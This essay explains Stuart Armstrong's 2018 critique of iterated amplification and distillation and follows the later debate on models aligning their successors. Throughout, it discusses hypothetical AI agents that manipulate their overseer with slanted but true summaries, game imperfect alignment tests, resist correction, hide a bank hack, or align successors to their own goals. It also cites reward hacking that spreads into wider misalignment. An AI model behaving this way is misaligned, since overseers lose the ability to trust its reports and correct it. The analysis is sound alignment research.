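# Stuart Armstrong's 2018 objections to iterated amplification and distillation

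## How iterated amplification is meant to keep an AI aligned

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that are far more capable than people and still try to do what people want. Christiano formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Stuart Armstrong published a critique of IDA on 27 March 2018. He had already worked on Oracles (AI systems that people keep contained and use only to answer questions) and co-written a paper on why agents tend to resist changes to their goals.

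Iterated amplification builds a strong agent out of a weak one in many small rounds. Each round is meant to preserve whatever made the previous agent safe. Armstrong's main objection was that no such property carries over automatically from a weak agent to a strong one.

### Training on work that nobody can check

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. A program can supply this for Go by checking who won, and people can supply it for image labelling. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, where a person can neither do the job nor judge whether someone else has done it well. One could build the transit system and see how it performs, but each piece of feedback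 would take about ten years. One could also train on a more convenient measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but an agent that optimizes hard for that measure may do best by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described the same difficulty as a tradeoff in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), the exposition that Armstrong mainly worked from. If we reward an agent for the eventual consequences of its actions, it can find strategies no human would have thought of, and some of those may be disastrous even though they score well. If we train it to imitate a human expert, much of that risk goes away, but the agent stays at roughly the expert's level. Christiano proposed using only imitation and similarly narrow training, and getting past the human level by changing what the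 agent imitates.

### The loop

The scheme starts with a human overseer, H, and a simple agent, A[0]. A[0] is no smarter than H, but it runs faster, and H can use many copies of it at once.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work through the question of which of two transit designs is better. H asks one copy of A[0] which design would be more useful, asks another which would cost less, and has others look for risks in each. H can break these questions down further, for example by dividing cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H then reads the answers and chooses a design. This takes value judgments as well as facts, since someone has to decide how to compare the benefits and which risks are acceptable. This process is called amplification, and Amplify(H, A[0]) denotes the group made up of H and the copies of A[0].

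The group gives better answers than A[0] alone, but it is slow and resource-intensive, so the next step, distillation, trains a faster agent to replace it. The original question and H's final answer become one of many training examples, from which a new agent, A[1], learns to produce directly the answer that the group would have given. The tree of subquestions is discarded once it has generated the training data. A[1] does not have to follow the same steps, and Christiano and colleagues expect it often to solve the problem in a quite different way.

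H then begins again with copies of A[1], which can handle larger pieces of the question than A[0] could. In general:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H appears on the right-hand side in every round, so there is always a human in the loop. (In practice, Christiano and colleagues also train a model to predict H's choices, which saves H from having to answer every question in person.)

A commenter on Cotra's exposition worked out how quickly the agent's capability grows in an idealised case. Suppose H always consults two copies of the current agent, and A[0] is no help at all. Then A[1] imitates one person working alone, A[2] imitates a person with two such helpers, or three people in total, and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. If every imitation is perfect, ten rounds give the equivalent of 1,023 people.

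Accounts differ on where the chain starts. Cotra assumes that A[0] can already do a personal assistant's work about as well as H can. Another commenter called this misleading and reported that Christiano had said it would probably be corrected. In the 2018 paper, the agent starts by answering at random, H ignores it, and it first learns to copy the simple answers H can give unaided. The recursion works the same way from either starting point, though an agent that starts at random has much more to learn.

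Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which has a neural network that suggests moves. A search procedure (the amplification) runs the network many times to find better moves than the network would suggest by itself. Training (the distillation) then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose. An important difference is that Go has rules that settle who won, while in IDA nothing outside the loop defines a good answer. The standard is implicit in how H splits up questions and combines the answers.

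Christiano and colleagues did show that the loop can run without an outside standard. They tried it on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm playing the part of H. In one of them, the agent sees a rule σ for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item x ends up after many shuffles. The stand-in for H knows little more than that 2k shuffles are the same as k shuffles done twice:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

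Once the agent can do two shuffles, the group can do four, and once the agent has learned four from the group, the group can do eight. Across the five problems, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of calls to the hand-written H, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The paper states explicitly that these results do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. The results also measure only capability and can't test whether values survive repeated training, because a rule for composing shuffles has no values.

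### Three assumptions and an induction

Cotra lists three properties that the scheme seems to need, and warns that they are probably not sufficient.

1. Distillation robustly preserves alignment. Given an aligned overseer, narrow training can produce a much faster agent that behaves as the overseer would have, without introducing misaligned optimisation or losing important parts of what the overseer values.
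2. Amplification robustly preserves alignment. Given an aligned agent, there is some way of calling on many copies of it that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation.
3. At least some human experts can repeat amplification until they reach arbitrarily high capability at the task.

The claim about human experts rests on the idea of a threshold above which a person could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given similarly intelligent assistants and unlimited time and memory. Cotra offers no proof of this strong claim. Each single round requires much less. Christiano and colleagues note that the teamwork does not have to be efficient, because if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next agent can still learn from the group. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and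 conflicting incentives that copies of one agent would not have. In the network-security example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), H must see that defending the network means considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. H must also be able to do the smallest pieces, such as telling whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

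The assumptions about distillation and amplification carry the case for safety, and together they have the form of a proof by induction:

- A[0] is aligned.
- If A[n] is aligned, then Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned.
- If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, then A[n+1] is aligned.
- So every agent in the chain is aligned, however many rounds there are.

In Cotra's account, each copy of A[0] acts as a human assistant would, so we can hope that the group is aligned. A[1] learns from the group by methods that introduce no new behaviour, so we can hope that A[1] is aligned too, and so on up the chain. Christiano had written earlier, in June 2017, of preserving benignity as an "inductive invariant" (*Corrigibility*, Christiano 2017). A benign agent is one that optimises in accordance with our preferences.

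Nobody could tell whether the fiftieth agent was safe by inspecting it, but on this argument it is enough to understand the one kind of step that produces each agent from the last. For the argument to work, "aligned" has to mean the same thing at every step. Armstrong thought it could not, since an agent may be safe with one set of tasks and powers and unsafe with another.

Christiano (2018) defines alignment quite narrowly in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. An AI is aligned with H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and skill. An AI that buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned AI can even be wrong about morality or build an unaligned AI by accident. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what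 it means for a machine learning system to be trying to do something. By December 2021, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

That post first appeared on 7 April 2018, eleven days after Armstrong's. Armstrong had taken an aligned AI to be one that "would act in our interests", which defines alignment by what the AI does. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "aligned" means. Defining alignment by the AI's motives instead would not resolve all of it, because those motives would also have to be preserved through every round of amplification and distillation.

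An agent is corrigible, in Christiano's broad sense, if it helps its users find and correct mistakes in it, keeps them informed about its behaviour and leaves them in effective control. Christiano relied on corrigibility to catch any gradual drift in values as the agents grew stronger. Cotra's exposition does not mention it, as Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's work, pointed out underneath Armstrong's post. Dai called corrigibility central to how the scheme is supposed to achieve alignment. Armstrong's first critique therefore addressed a version of IDA without its main safeguard. He took up corrigibility in a separate post two weeks later.

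### The prize and Armstrong's entry

Armstrong's post was an entry in a contest that Christiano (2018) announced in *Prize for probable problems*. He offered $10,000 for the best evidence that this approach to AI safety was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. Entrants only had to post a link in the comments, and older work was eligible. Christiano did not promise that the decisions would be defensible, and said the point was to understand the challenges a little better.

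Christiano already had a list of obstacles that might make the approach fail. Some parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely. (One commenter suggested creative insight as an example, since people cannot see how their own minds produce it.) Amplification might magnify certain errors or certain kinds of malign optimisation. Corrigibility might turn out to be incoherent or too hard to learn, or amplification might fail to preserve it. Since Christiano knew of many possible problems, he most welcomed entries that also considered the natural fixes and showed that they fail.

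The money went to three people other than Armstrong. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and surrounding discussion on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. The user eric_langlois received $3,000 for an argument about security. Each copy of the agent was to see only a small fragment of the input, so that nobody could slip it a corrupting message. But eric_langlois argued that a system assembled from such copies could probably still carry out any computation, so a hostile input might make the whole system misbehave even if no single copy had been corrupted. William_S received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would leave people less optimistic, which Christiano classed as a clarification rather than a new observation.

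I would not read much into Armstrong's absence from that list, because Christiano had framed the judging so loosely.

 The post itself, Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), makes four criticisms and gives each a different weight:

1. "Preserve alignment" is not a valid concept, because an agent is aligned only in certain circumstances and at certain levels of power (part of the core of the critique).
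2. Like any other approach to alignment, the method needs solutions to many further problems, such as how to stop the agents from manipulating H and how to settle H's contradictory preferences (also part of the core).
3. The process may generate powerful agents inside the system that try to manipulate it (a strong extra worry).
4. If someone did solve those further problems, there might not be much left for the method to do (the point about which Armstrong was least certain).

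Armstrong had "no real objections" to the distillation step. He thought its success was more of an empirical question than a theoretical one, and remarked only that it might introduce small amounts of noise and error. Readers often remember the post as an argument that small copying errors pile up from round to round, but detailed calculations of how errors compound came mostly from other critics. When Armstrong later imagined a very advanced agent working on a problem of immense impact, he set distillation aside and pictured H surrounded by many copies of the previous agent, dependent on them for every summary and prediction.

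## Does alignment at one level carry over to the next?

Armstrong's first criticism starts from the claim that AI systems are generally aligned only under certain conditions. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives three examples. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, an Oracle as long as it stays contained, and a toy agent that moves boxes as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. The exception would be a "friendly AI", a hypothetical system that acts in our interests in almost all circumstances and at any level of power. Armstrong applied the claim to people too, since in many situations someone can make a person act against their own interests.

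The next premise is that every round of IDA changes the conditions. In many informal descriptions of the scheme, A[n+1] takes on more important or more general tasks than A[n] did, and it has more ways of carrying them out. Armstrong wrote T[n] for the tasks that A[n] will attempt and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose among, as a stand-in for its power. If Aligned(A, T, P) means that agent A is aligned on tasks T using policies P, then a process could "preserve alignment" in this sense:

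Aligned(A[n], T[n], P[n]) ⇒ Aligned(A[n+1], T[n], P[n])

Armstrong agreed that we can probably find a process that does this. But the scheme needs something else:

Aligned(A[n], T[n], P[n]) ⇒ Aligned(A[n+1], T[n+1], P[n+1])

Under the weaker condition, the induction cannot continue past one round. The condition guarantees that A[1] is safe doing A[0]'s job with A[0]'s options, but the next step requires that A[1] be safe doing its own job with its own options. Even if safety on A[0]'s job were preserved through any number of rounds, we would know only that later agents could be trusted with that job.

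Armstrong gives the spam filter only one sentence, which can be expanded as follows. Suppose A[n] labels messages as spam or not spam, and was trained to make as few wrong labels as possible. T[n] is the labelling, and P[n] contains only rules for assigning labels. With those options, A[n] can make few mistakes only by sorting the mail well, which is what the user wants. If we then train A[n+1] to behave as A[n] did, it also sorts the same mail well, so alignment on T[n] using P[n] carries over.

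Then we let A[n+1] block senders. Even if the task stays the same, an agent that aims for few wrong labels can now do better by blocking everyone whose messages are hard to classify, such as a friend who writes mostly about cheap flights. Changing the task can also do harm, even if the agent's options stay the same. If a company uses the filter to decide which customer complaints reach its safety team, a rule that discards frantic, badly spelled messages may discard the most important ones. In both cases the copying worked perfectly, but A[n] already had these tendencies and had no opportunity to do harm with them.

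A commenter on a later post by Armstrong gave a similar example with numbers. An AI is aligned except in how much energy it uses, and its consumption starts at one watt and rises tenfold with each round. For most of the first ten rounds, nobody has any reason to care. After ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts, which is clearly a problem, and after nineteen it uses 10 billion gigawatts, more than fifty times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

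Christiano defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do, which avoids part of this problem. A filter that minimises wrong labels was never trying to do what the user wants, so by his definition it was never aligned and its later behaviour is not a counterexample. An assistant that is trying to help could keep trying as its options grow. But it is hard to know which kind of agent we have. If the options at level n are narrow enough, an agent trying to help and one trying to minimise wrong labels will do the same thing, so we can't distinguish them by watching their behaviour at that level.

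### Tasks that depend on their context

Armstrong also argued that a subagent can't establish its own alignment by looking only at its task. For example, whether an AI should seize someone depends on whether that person is an escaped prisoner. Similarly, cutting people open can be acceptable in surgery, and manipulating people's emotions can be acceptable in a film they have paid to see. Armstrong's main example is killing a pigeon, which is quite different if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon than if it is a common pigeon in a city with too many pigeons and a lot of famous statues. Even an agent with the harmless job of driving a virtuous person to an important meeting has to know which of these a pigeon in the road is.

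This is awkward for IDA, where most agents see only a small piece of the problem. Armstrong considered two solutions and rejected both. H could send the full context to every subagent, but the work was split up so that only the top agent had to think about the whole problem. Or H could specify in advance every tradeoff the subagent might meet, but Armstrong thought that for anything complicated this was as hard as building a friendly AI.

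A third option is to let the subagent ask. A driver who sees a strange bird can brake and call the office. People often do this at work without knowing their employer's whole strategy, and I think it makes the dilemma less severe than Armstrong suggested. But a driver who has never heard of rare pigeons won't call, because he won't notice that the bird might matter.

A commenter who had been working with Ought, a research organisation that studied this way of dividing up work, agreed that the scheme did not guarantee alignment, but hoped that people could isolate the moral problems in a few very specific questions and test those thoroughly. The pigeon example counts against that hope, because driving to a meeting doesn't look like a moral problem until the bird appears.

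### Alignment that includes judging the successor

Armstrong discussed this with Christiano and reported the outcome on 10 September 2018. In Armstrong's simplified picture, A[n] checks that A[n+1] is still aligned, A[n−1] checks A[n], and so on down to A[0] and H. This seems doable if we think of each agent as "nice", since a nice agent should be able to recognise another. But A[n] may be nice only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain policies, in which case we can't infer anything about A[n+1] from its niceness.

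Christiano confirmed that "alignment" had a stronger meaning here. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it also assesses the decisions of the agent above it in a way that preserves alignment, including this very ability to preserve it. Roughly:

S(A) = A takes no unaligned actions, and every successor that A approves also has S

Armstrong granted that this property carries over by induction, so if A[0] has S and each agent approves the next, then every agent has S. But he found it far less intuitive than niceness. The definition makes the inductive step true almost automatically, so the difficulty is in establishing that A[0] has S. H has to be confident that A[0] behaves well, that it will approve only more powerful agents that behave well, that those agents will do the same with still more powerful ones, and so on through levels H will never understand. Another commenter doubted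 that A[n] would be capable enough to assess A[n+1] at all, even if it had good intentions.

Armstrong expected any concept of alignment, C, to meet one of four fates:

1. C does not carry through the induction.
2. C already contains the whole of a friendly utility function (a complete measure of what is good for us). The induction works but does nothing.
3. C carries through and the induction does some work, but C is too narrow to define a good candidate for a friendly utility function.
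4. C carries through, the induction does some work and the result is friendly, but only one or two steps are actually needed.

Armstrong thought the first three were more likely. The fourth might arise if we had a utility function that would be friendly once we had solved a few specific problems. We could then build a few levels of higher intelligence to solve them, with physical or motivational constraints to stop things going wrong in the meantime. That would be a much shorter chain than the one Christiano had in mind.

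One commenter agreed that the first three outcomes would cover nearly everything if each A[n] were maximising some simple utility function, but said the early agents need not do this. An agent could want to help people, know that it doesn't know how best to do so, and so ask for feedback and defer to them when appropriate. It might eventually learn a friendly utility function and start maximising it, but it could keep deferring for many rounds before then. The commenter didn't claim a strong view, but found it plausible that the induction would hold and would have "actually mattered".

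I think this is the best reply to Armstrong's list, because it describes a useful property that doesn't require a finished account of human values. But it doesn't show that the property lasts. An agent may defer to people only while they know more than it does, which would make its deference conditional, like the spam filter's good behaviour.

### Aligned parts and the whole they make up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a related objection on 16 March 2018, before Armstrong's post came out. It appeared that May as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies inserted. While Armstrong asks what happens between one level and the next, Yudkowsky argues that many aligned agents working together within a single amplification step need not be aligned as a group.

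The argument borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person who knows only English producing fluent Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese, since the person doesn't. Yudkowsky disagrees and thinks the whole system can understand what the person does not. He concludes that a good person who carries out steps of a computation they don't understand can't make the computation good, just as someone who can't read the Chinese they are producing can't express their own taste in restaurant orders.

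Christiano had described an amplified group as people who each live for one day and route messages to each other, where nobody sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires understanding calculus, if each member starts the day knowing arithmetic and ends it knowing algebra. If the group did manage it, no member could tell whether the group was using the method for good or evil. Yudkowsky worried that the members would in effect be running an AI they did not understand.

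Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures in a system and does not simply appear when parts are combined. He said the case for amplification had never been that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". The plan was to build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that this would put everyone "back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Armstrong was about how far people can break down cognitive work, and he hoped to settle it by running experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

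That reply includes a definite condition for amplification to meet, but no way to check it when nobody in the group sees the whole. Yudkowsky also objected that an amplified group, unlike a Go program, has no measure of success beyond the opinions it converges to. Christiano thought that measure was enough, because he expected people, even those with little time to think, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face.

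In April 2018 Christiano had also divided the goal into two guarantees, which he hoped to establish by induction. A performance guarantee means that the agent does well on average, and a control guarantee means that it behaves reasonably even in the worst case. The spam filter could meet the performance guarantee on ordinary mail for years. The control guarantee is much closer to what Armstrong was asking for, since it covers rare and unfamiliar inputs. But someone has to establish it again at each level, because the worst harm an agent can do increases as P[n] grows.

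### Using model N to align model N+1

The same induction reappeared in late 2025 in an argument about large language models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, cited research on these models to argue that intent alignment "is basically happening". In *Will we get alignment by default*, a recorded debate about the post, he argued that each generation of AI could help align the next, all the way to superintelligence. His opponent thought that we may get only one try and that current methods are too weak to scale.

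Garriga-Alonso put the case most explicitly in a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team. Garriga-Alonso argued that if model N is aligned, it can help us align model N+1. N+1 is less capable than N for most of its training, so, on this argument, people can give it good values early and then maintain them. Garriga-Alonso compared this to induction, with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, as the base case.

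Training the successor while it is still weak is a sensible answer to the worry that it will outwit its overseer, but it answers Armstrong less completely, because a weak model has few options and so gives us little evidence of what it will do with more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made much the same point about P[n] without using the notation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as expecting problems particularly when AI systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful, since the range of possible actions "expands radically after that threshold".

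Hubinger agreed that using each model to align the next was "the main hope/plan" and gave it a reasonable chance of working. He thought current models were pretty well aligned, but also that people could still understand what those models were doing by reviewing it directly. Once a model does things too complex for its overseers to follow, they lose any reliable way to find out whether it behaved well. (Models have become much more capable in the year since, so the point about direct review may already be out of date.)

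He was especially concerned that the gap between one model and the next would widen. He described AI progress as "a smooth exponential", which would mean that each overseer faces a harder job than the last. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, objected that whether the gap widens depends entirely on the units. Elo ratings, used in chess, convert a difference in score into a probability of winning. On a public leaderboard of chatbots that uses such ratings, the top scores had risen at a roughly constant rate. A constant difference in rating means that each new model beats the previous one about equally often.

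The commenter applied the same reasoning to measurements by the evaluator METR of the task length that models can complete half the time. That length has been growing exponentially. Suppose the old model completes one-hour tasks half the time and the new one completes two-hour tasks half the time. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour pieces, the old model completes both with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. At every doubling, the new model then succeeds 50% of the time and the old one 25%, which looks more like a constant gap than a growing one.

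Hubinger replied that one can't always split a task like this, and that overseeing a smarter system may be one of the tasks that can't be split. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the same issue in 2018. Hubinger also cited AI revenue, which has grown exponentially. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* complicates the claim of steady progress. It finds that several measures clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, though perhaps mainly on work whose correctness is easy to check. None of these measures shows how much harder it is to oversee the next model, which is what matters here.

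Hubinger also worried that a misaligned model would help to design its successor. Even a model unable to take over the world could align its successor to itself instead of to us, and leave the takeover to the more capable system. Christiano's strengthened induction would then apply to the wrong property, because a disposition to approve only successors that share one's goals can pass from each model to the next whatever those goals are.

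The same training may also produce different results in a more capable model. Hubinger thinks of a language model as able to take on many personas. A weak model will imitate a superintelligent AI badly, so training that rewards success will favour other personas. A stronger model can do it better, and the training may then favour superintelligent personas, including misaligned ones that are good at hiding. Garriga-Alonso doubted this because the text that models learn from contains no real superintelligence to imitate.

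A writer on LessWrong has suggested that the chain could also break because some model will be able to build its successor but not align it. Capability is fairly easy to verify, since one can ask a supposed superintelligence to make a trillion dollars. Verifying alignment means telling an honest system from one that is good at deceiving, which gets harder as the systems get smarter. The writer tentatively suggested requiring a stricter property that implies alignment and is easier to check, if anyone can find one.

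### The sandwiching experiment

Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) as evidence that the inductive step works. The design is known as sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of experts who can check the results. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Some questions were about stories of around 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the chatbot for much of the content. People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone.

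Garriga-Alonso concluded that most of the available evidence suggests iterated distillation and amplification works. Several commenters thought the experiment showed much less. One argued that the pairs did well because people and AIs were good at different things, an advantage that should shrink as AIs become better at nearly everything. Another, who had worked on a follow-up, reported that participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. This suggested that participants mostly relied on their own knowledge and deferred to the chatbot when unsure.

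The same commenter looked at transcripts from the story questions. In one, the chatbot proposed an answer, the participant asked for the supporting passage, and the passage turned out to support a different answer. Human oversight succeeded there, but it depended on the person being the better reader. Garriga-Alonso replied that the important test is whether weak humans with a strong, fairly well-aligned AI can supervise a stronger AI, and that he found the results encouraging on this. The results show that people can get useful knowledge from a system that knows things they don't. But the experiment covers a single level with a 2022 chatbot, and nobody used the combination of person and chatbot to train a successor.

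### How far alignment training generalises

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also gives some evidence on whether training in one setting shapes behaviour in another. In an experiment called *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model documents about AIs that pander to the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. They then trained it to show some of the traits described in the documents, and it picked up the others without being trained to show them. Hubinger hopes good traits might spread in the same way, so that developers could teach a model about all the traits they want and train only the ones easiest to check.

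Bad behaviour can spread too. Hubinger reports that some models that learned to cheat on their training tasks (reward hacking) also became misaligned in other ways. So far people have spotted such misalignment fairly easily, but Hubinger expects later models to hide it better. I expect the spread of good behaviour to depend a good deal on what the training teaches, and I don't think developers can rely on good behaviour spreading yet.

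These results concern only how a model behaves outside the cases it was trained on. In IDA, each new agent is also more capable than the previous one, has more options, and was produced partly with the previous one's help. To test whether alignment carries over under those conditions, researchers would have to let one model help train a stronger one, give the stronger model powers that the first never had, and then use it to train another.

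## Can the overseer be manipulated, and does corrigibility prevent drift?

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers. The king gives the orders, but the ministers can lead him to any decision through their choice of words. By the later rounds, H similarly depends on copies of the previous agent for every summary and prediction.

If the copies were willing to coordinate their lies, H would have no defence. But Armstrong thought it was a more severe problem that true statements can also mislead people, and that nobody had worked out what makes a summary informative as well as accurate. Suppose H has to decide whether to close a hospital, and every copy leans slightly towards saving money. Each one puts the running costs at the top of its report and the longer ambulance journeys at the bottom. H closes the hospital, even though no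 copy has lied or conspired with another. Asking another copy for a second opinion won't help if it leans the same way.

Armstrong also doubted that a neutral summary always exists. People's preferences are partly undefined and partly contradictory, so every way of presenting the facts may change what H wants. Even if nobody manipulates H, H will settle many of the contradictions more or less at random. A religious fanatic might choose not to endorse doubt. Someone who values friendship but never defines it in enough detail might end up in a world where an empty ritual has replaced it. Armstrong suggested that H could stick to modest goals, such as building infrastructure for later use. But H would then need to know that a plan had no serious side effects, and the agents checking for them would be the ones H had reason to suspect.

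### How a manipulative agent could arise

None of this requires an agent that sets out to manipulate anyone. Armstrong described two ways in which the process could produce one anyway.

Suppose H runs many copies with different random seeds and stops as soon as one offers a plan H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to quickly produce plans that H will accept. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds of this, A[n+4] would be extremely good at manipulating H. By then, the only tools H had for finding the problem would already be corrupted by it.

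A rough calculation shows why H might not notice at first. Suppose a plan's appeal is its quality plus the persuasiveness of its presentation, and that these vary independently and by the same amount. If H accepts the first plan in the top tenth for appeal, that plan will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and persuasiveness. H therefore gets better plans and has good reason to be pleased with the method. The problem begins when better plans become hard to find but presentation is still easy to improve.

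Stricter checks leave this pressure in place. If H rejects agents that seem corrupt, the next round favours agents that seem honest, and a corrupt agent may find it easier than an honest one to look "more saintly than the saints". Armstrong expected that with any imperfect test for alignment, after enough rounds the agents would only be maximising their score on the test.

An overseer could also create a manipulative agent on purpose. H might trust their own judgment at level n but not the people who will oversee the more powerful agents later (one of whom may be H's future self). H could then ask the copies of A[n] for phrases that will sway those people and for advice on which tasks to delay or rush, and test some of the tricks on themselves. Distillation would turn all this into A[n+1], a goal-directed agent skilled at manipulation. H might do this with good intentions, such as preventing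 further drift, or because the agents' reports had begun to threaten H's faith or politics.

Armstrong thought he could easily patch both problems, and very likely the next ones he came up with. But patching a method until nobody can find another problem doesn't show that none remain. He wanted a principled reason to expect that problems would be very unlikely.

### Random walks and basins of attraction

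Without a definition of a good final agent, H can only judge each step by local criteria. Armstrong concluded that the process takes "a random walk in the space of minds", and saw no reason to think it would end up anywhere good.

A toy model helps to show how much depends on this. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real system. Let x be how far an agent's values lie from H's original values, in one direction or the other, and let each round add an independent random error e with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

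x' = x + e

Some errors cancel out, so the standard deviation of x grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching 10 after 100 rounds. A shared bias is worse because its errors all point the same way. A bias of 0.2 per round moves x by 20 over 100 rounds.

Christiano's answer to drift was corrigibility, which Armstrong's post had left out. Wei Dai explained in a comment on the post that each agent is supposed to learn corrigibility from H, and that it should correct itself from round to round. An AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to stop people from fixing them. Dai thought it would take bigger errors in learning corrigibility to make an AI resist correction, but warned that this "may well be a mirage". The approach would also fail if H were a fanatic who wasn't trying to be corrigible. Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of corrigibility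 work, and that it didn't solve the inconsistency of human values. Christiano answered that he could see many possible concerns with his use of corrigibility, but did not immediately see why inconsistent values would be one of them.

Christiano had argued in his 2017 essay on corrigibility that agents would correct their own errors. Even if an agent has only a rough idea of H's preferences, it knows that H would want it to have a better one, so it will try to build a successor that understands them better. Many different starting points therefore lead to the same place, and Christiano called these starting points a basin of attraction. He compared the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, which is much safer than walking on a balance beam.

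In the toy model, suppose each round removes a tenth of the error it inherits:

x' = 0.9x + e

The variance v settles where v = 0.81v + 1, which gives v ≈ 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. The constant push of 0.2 now moves x by 2 in the long run, whereas before it moved x by 20 in 100 rounds. With a weaker correction that removed only a hundredth of the error each round, the standard deviation would settle at about 7.

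Dai doubted that agents could learn corrigibility in the small pieces that IDA uses. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he compared corrigibility to translation. A translator can't list everything they know about a language, and needs to see a whole sentence to use much of that knowledge. If people's sense of how to be helpful works the same way, an overseer who sees only fragments will pass on an overly literal version of it.

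Christiano replied that an agent like this might make mistakes without being incorrigible. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. Under this definition, corrigibility is easier to achieve, but a corrigible agent can do a good deal of harm before anyone corrects it.

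### The billionaire's valet

Armstrong examined corrigibility in detail in *The limits of corrigibility* (10 April 2018). In one example, an ageing billionaire is writing his will and must divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks his valet for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A corrigible valet would choose a representative set, or ask what the billionaire wanted to judge the grandnephews on and choose pictures relevant to that.

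This gets harder when the billionaire doesn't know his own mind. Suppose he says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Should the valet coax him? What if only a very manipulative conversation would get him to admit it? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is badly mistaken about what he was like then. It isn't clear which version of him the valet should keep in control.

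In Armstrong's hardest case, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress administrative costs, health, animals, or people close to home. Each emphasis fits the billionaire's vague ideas but would leave him with different values. Banning threats and tricks wouldn't prevent this if an AI could change his values in the same way through a pleasant conversation. Armstrong concluded that we have to define corrigibility by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal version of those beliefs and values. To make that comparison, the AI would have to largely work out what people truly value.

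Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely, but thought it could be defined without looking at outcomes. He would ask the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it says it wants to get him to believe X, he can tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't endorse, and it should change its behaviour. If it gives a misleading answer, he can ask related questions until he finds an inconsistency. To avoid being caught after enough of these questions, the AI would have to construct an elaborate set of consistent lies. He hoped this would leave no unclear cases between an AI that behaves corrigibly and one that is working hard to deceive him.

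Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he noted that it doesn't help much when the AI has to work out the user's preferences, as in the charity case. It also relies heavily on the AI's answers being informative. If asked about its aims, the valet could say it was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, which "wouldn't even be a lie". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The valet's photographs don't fit neatly into either category, because the billionaire can inspect only the ones he sees.

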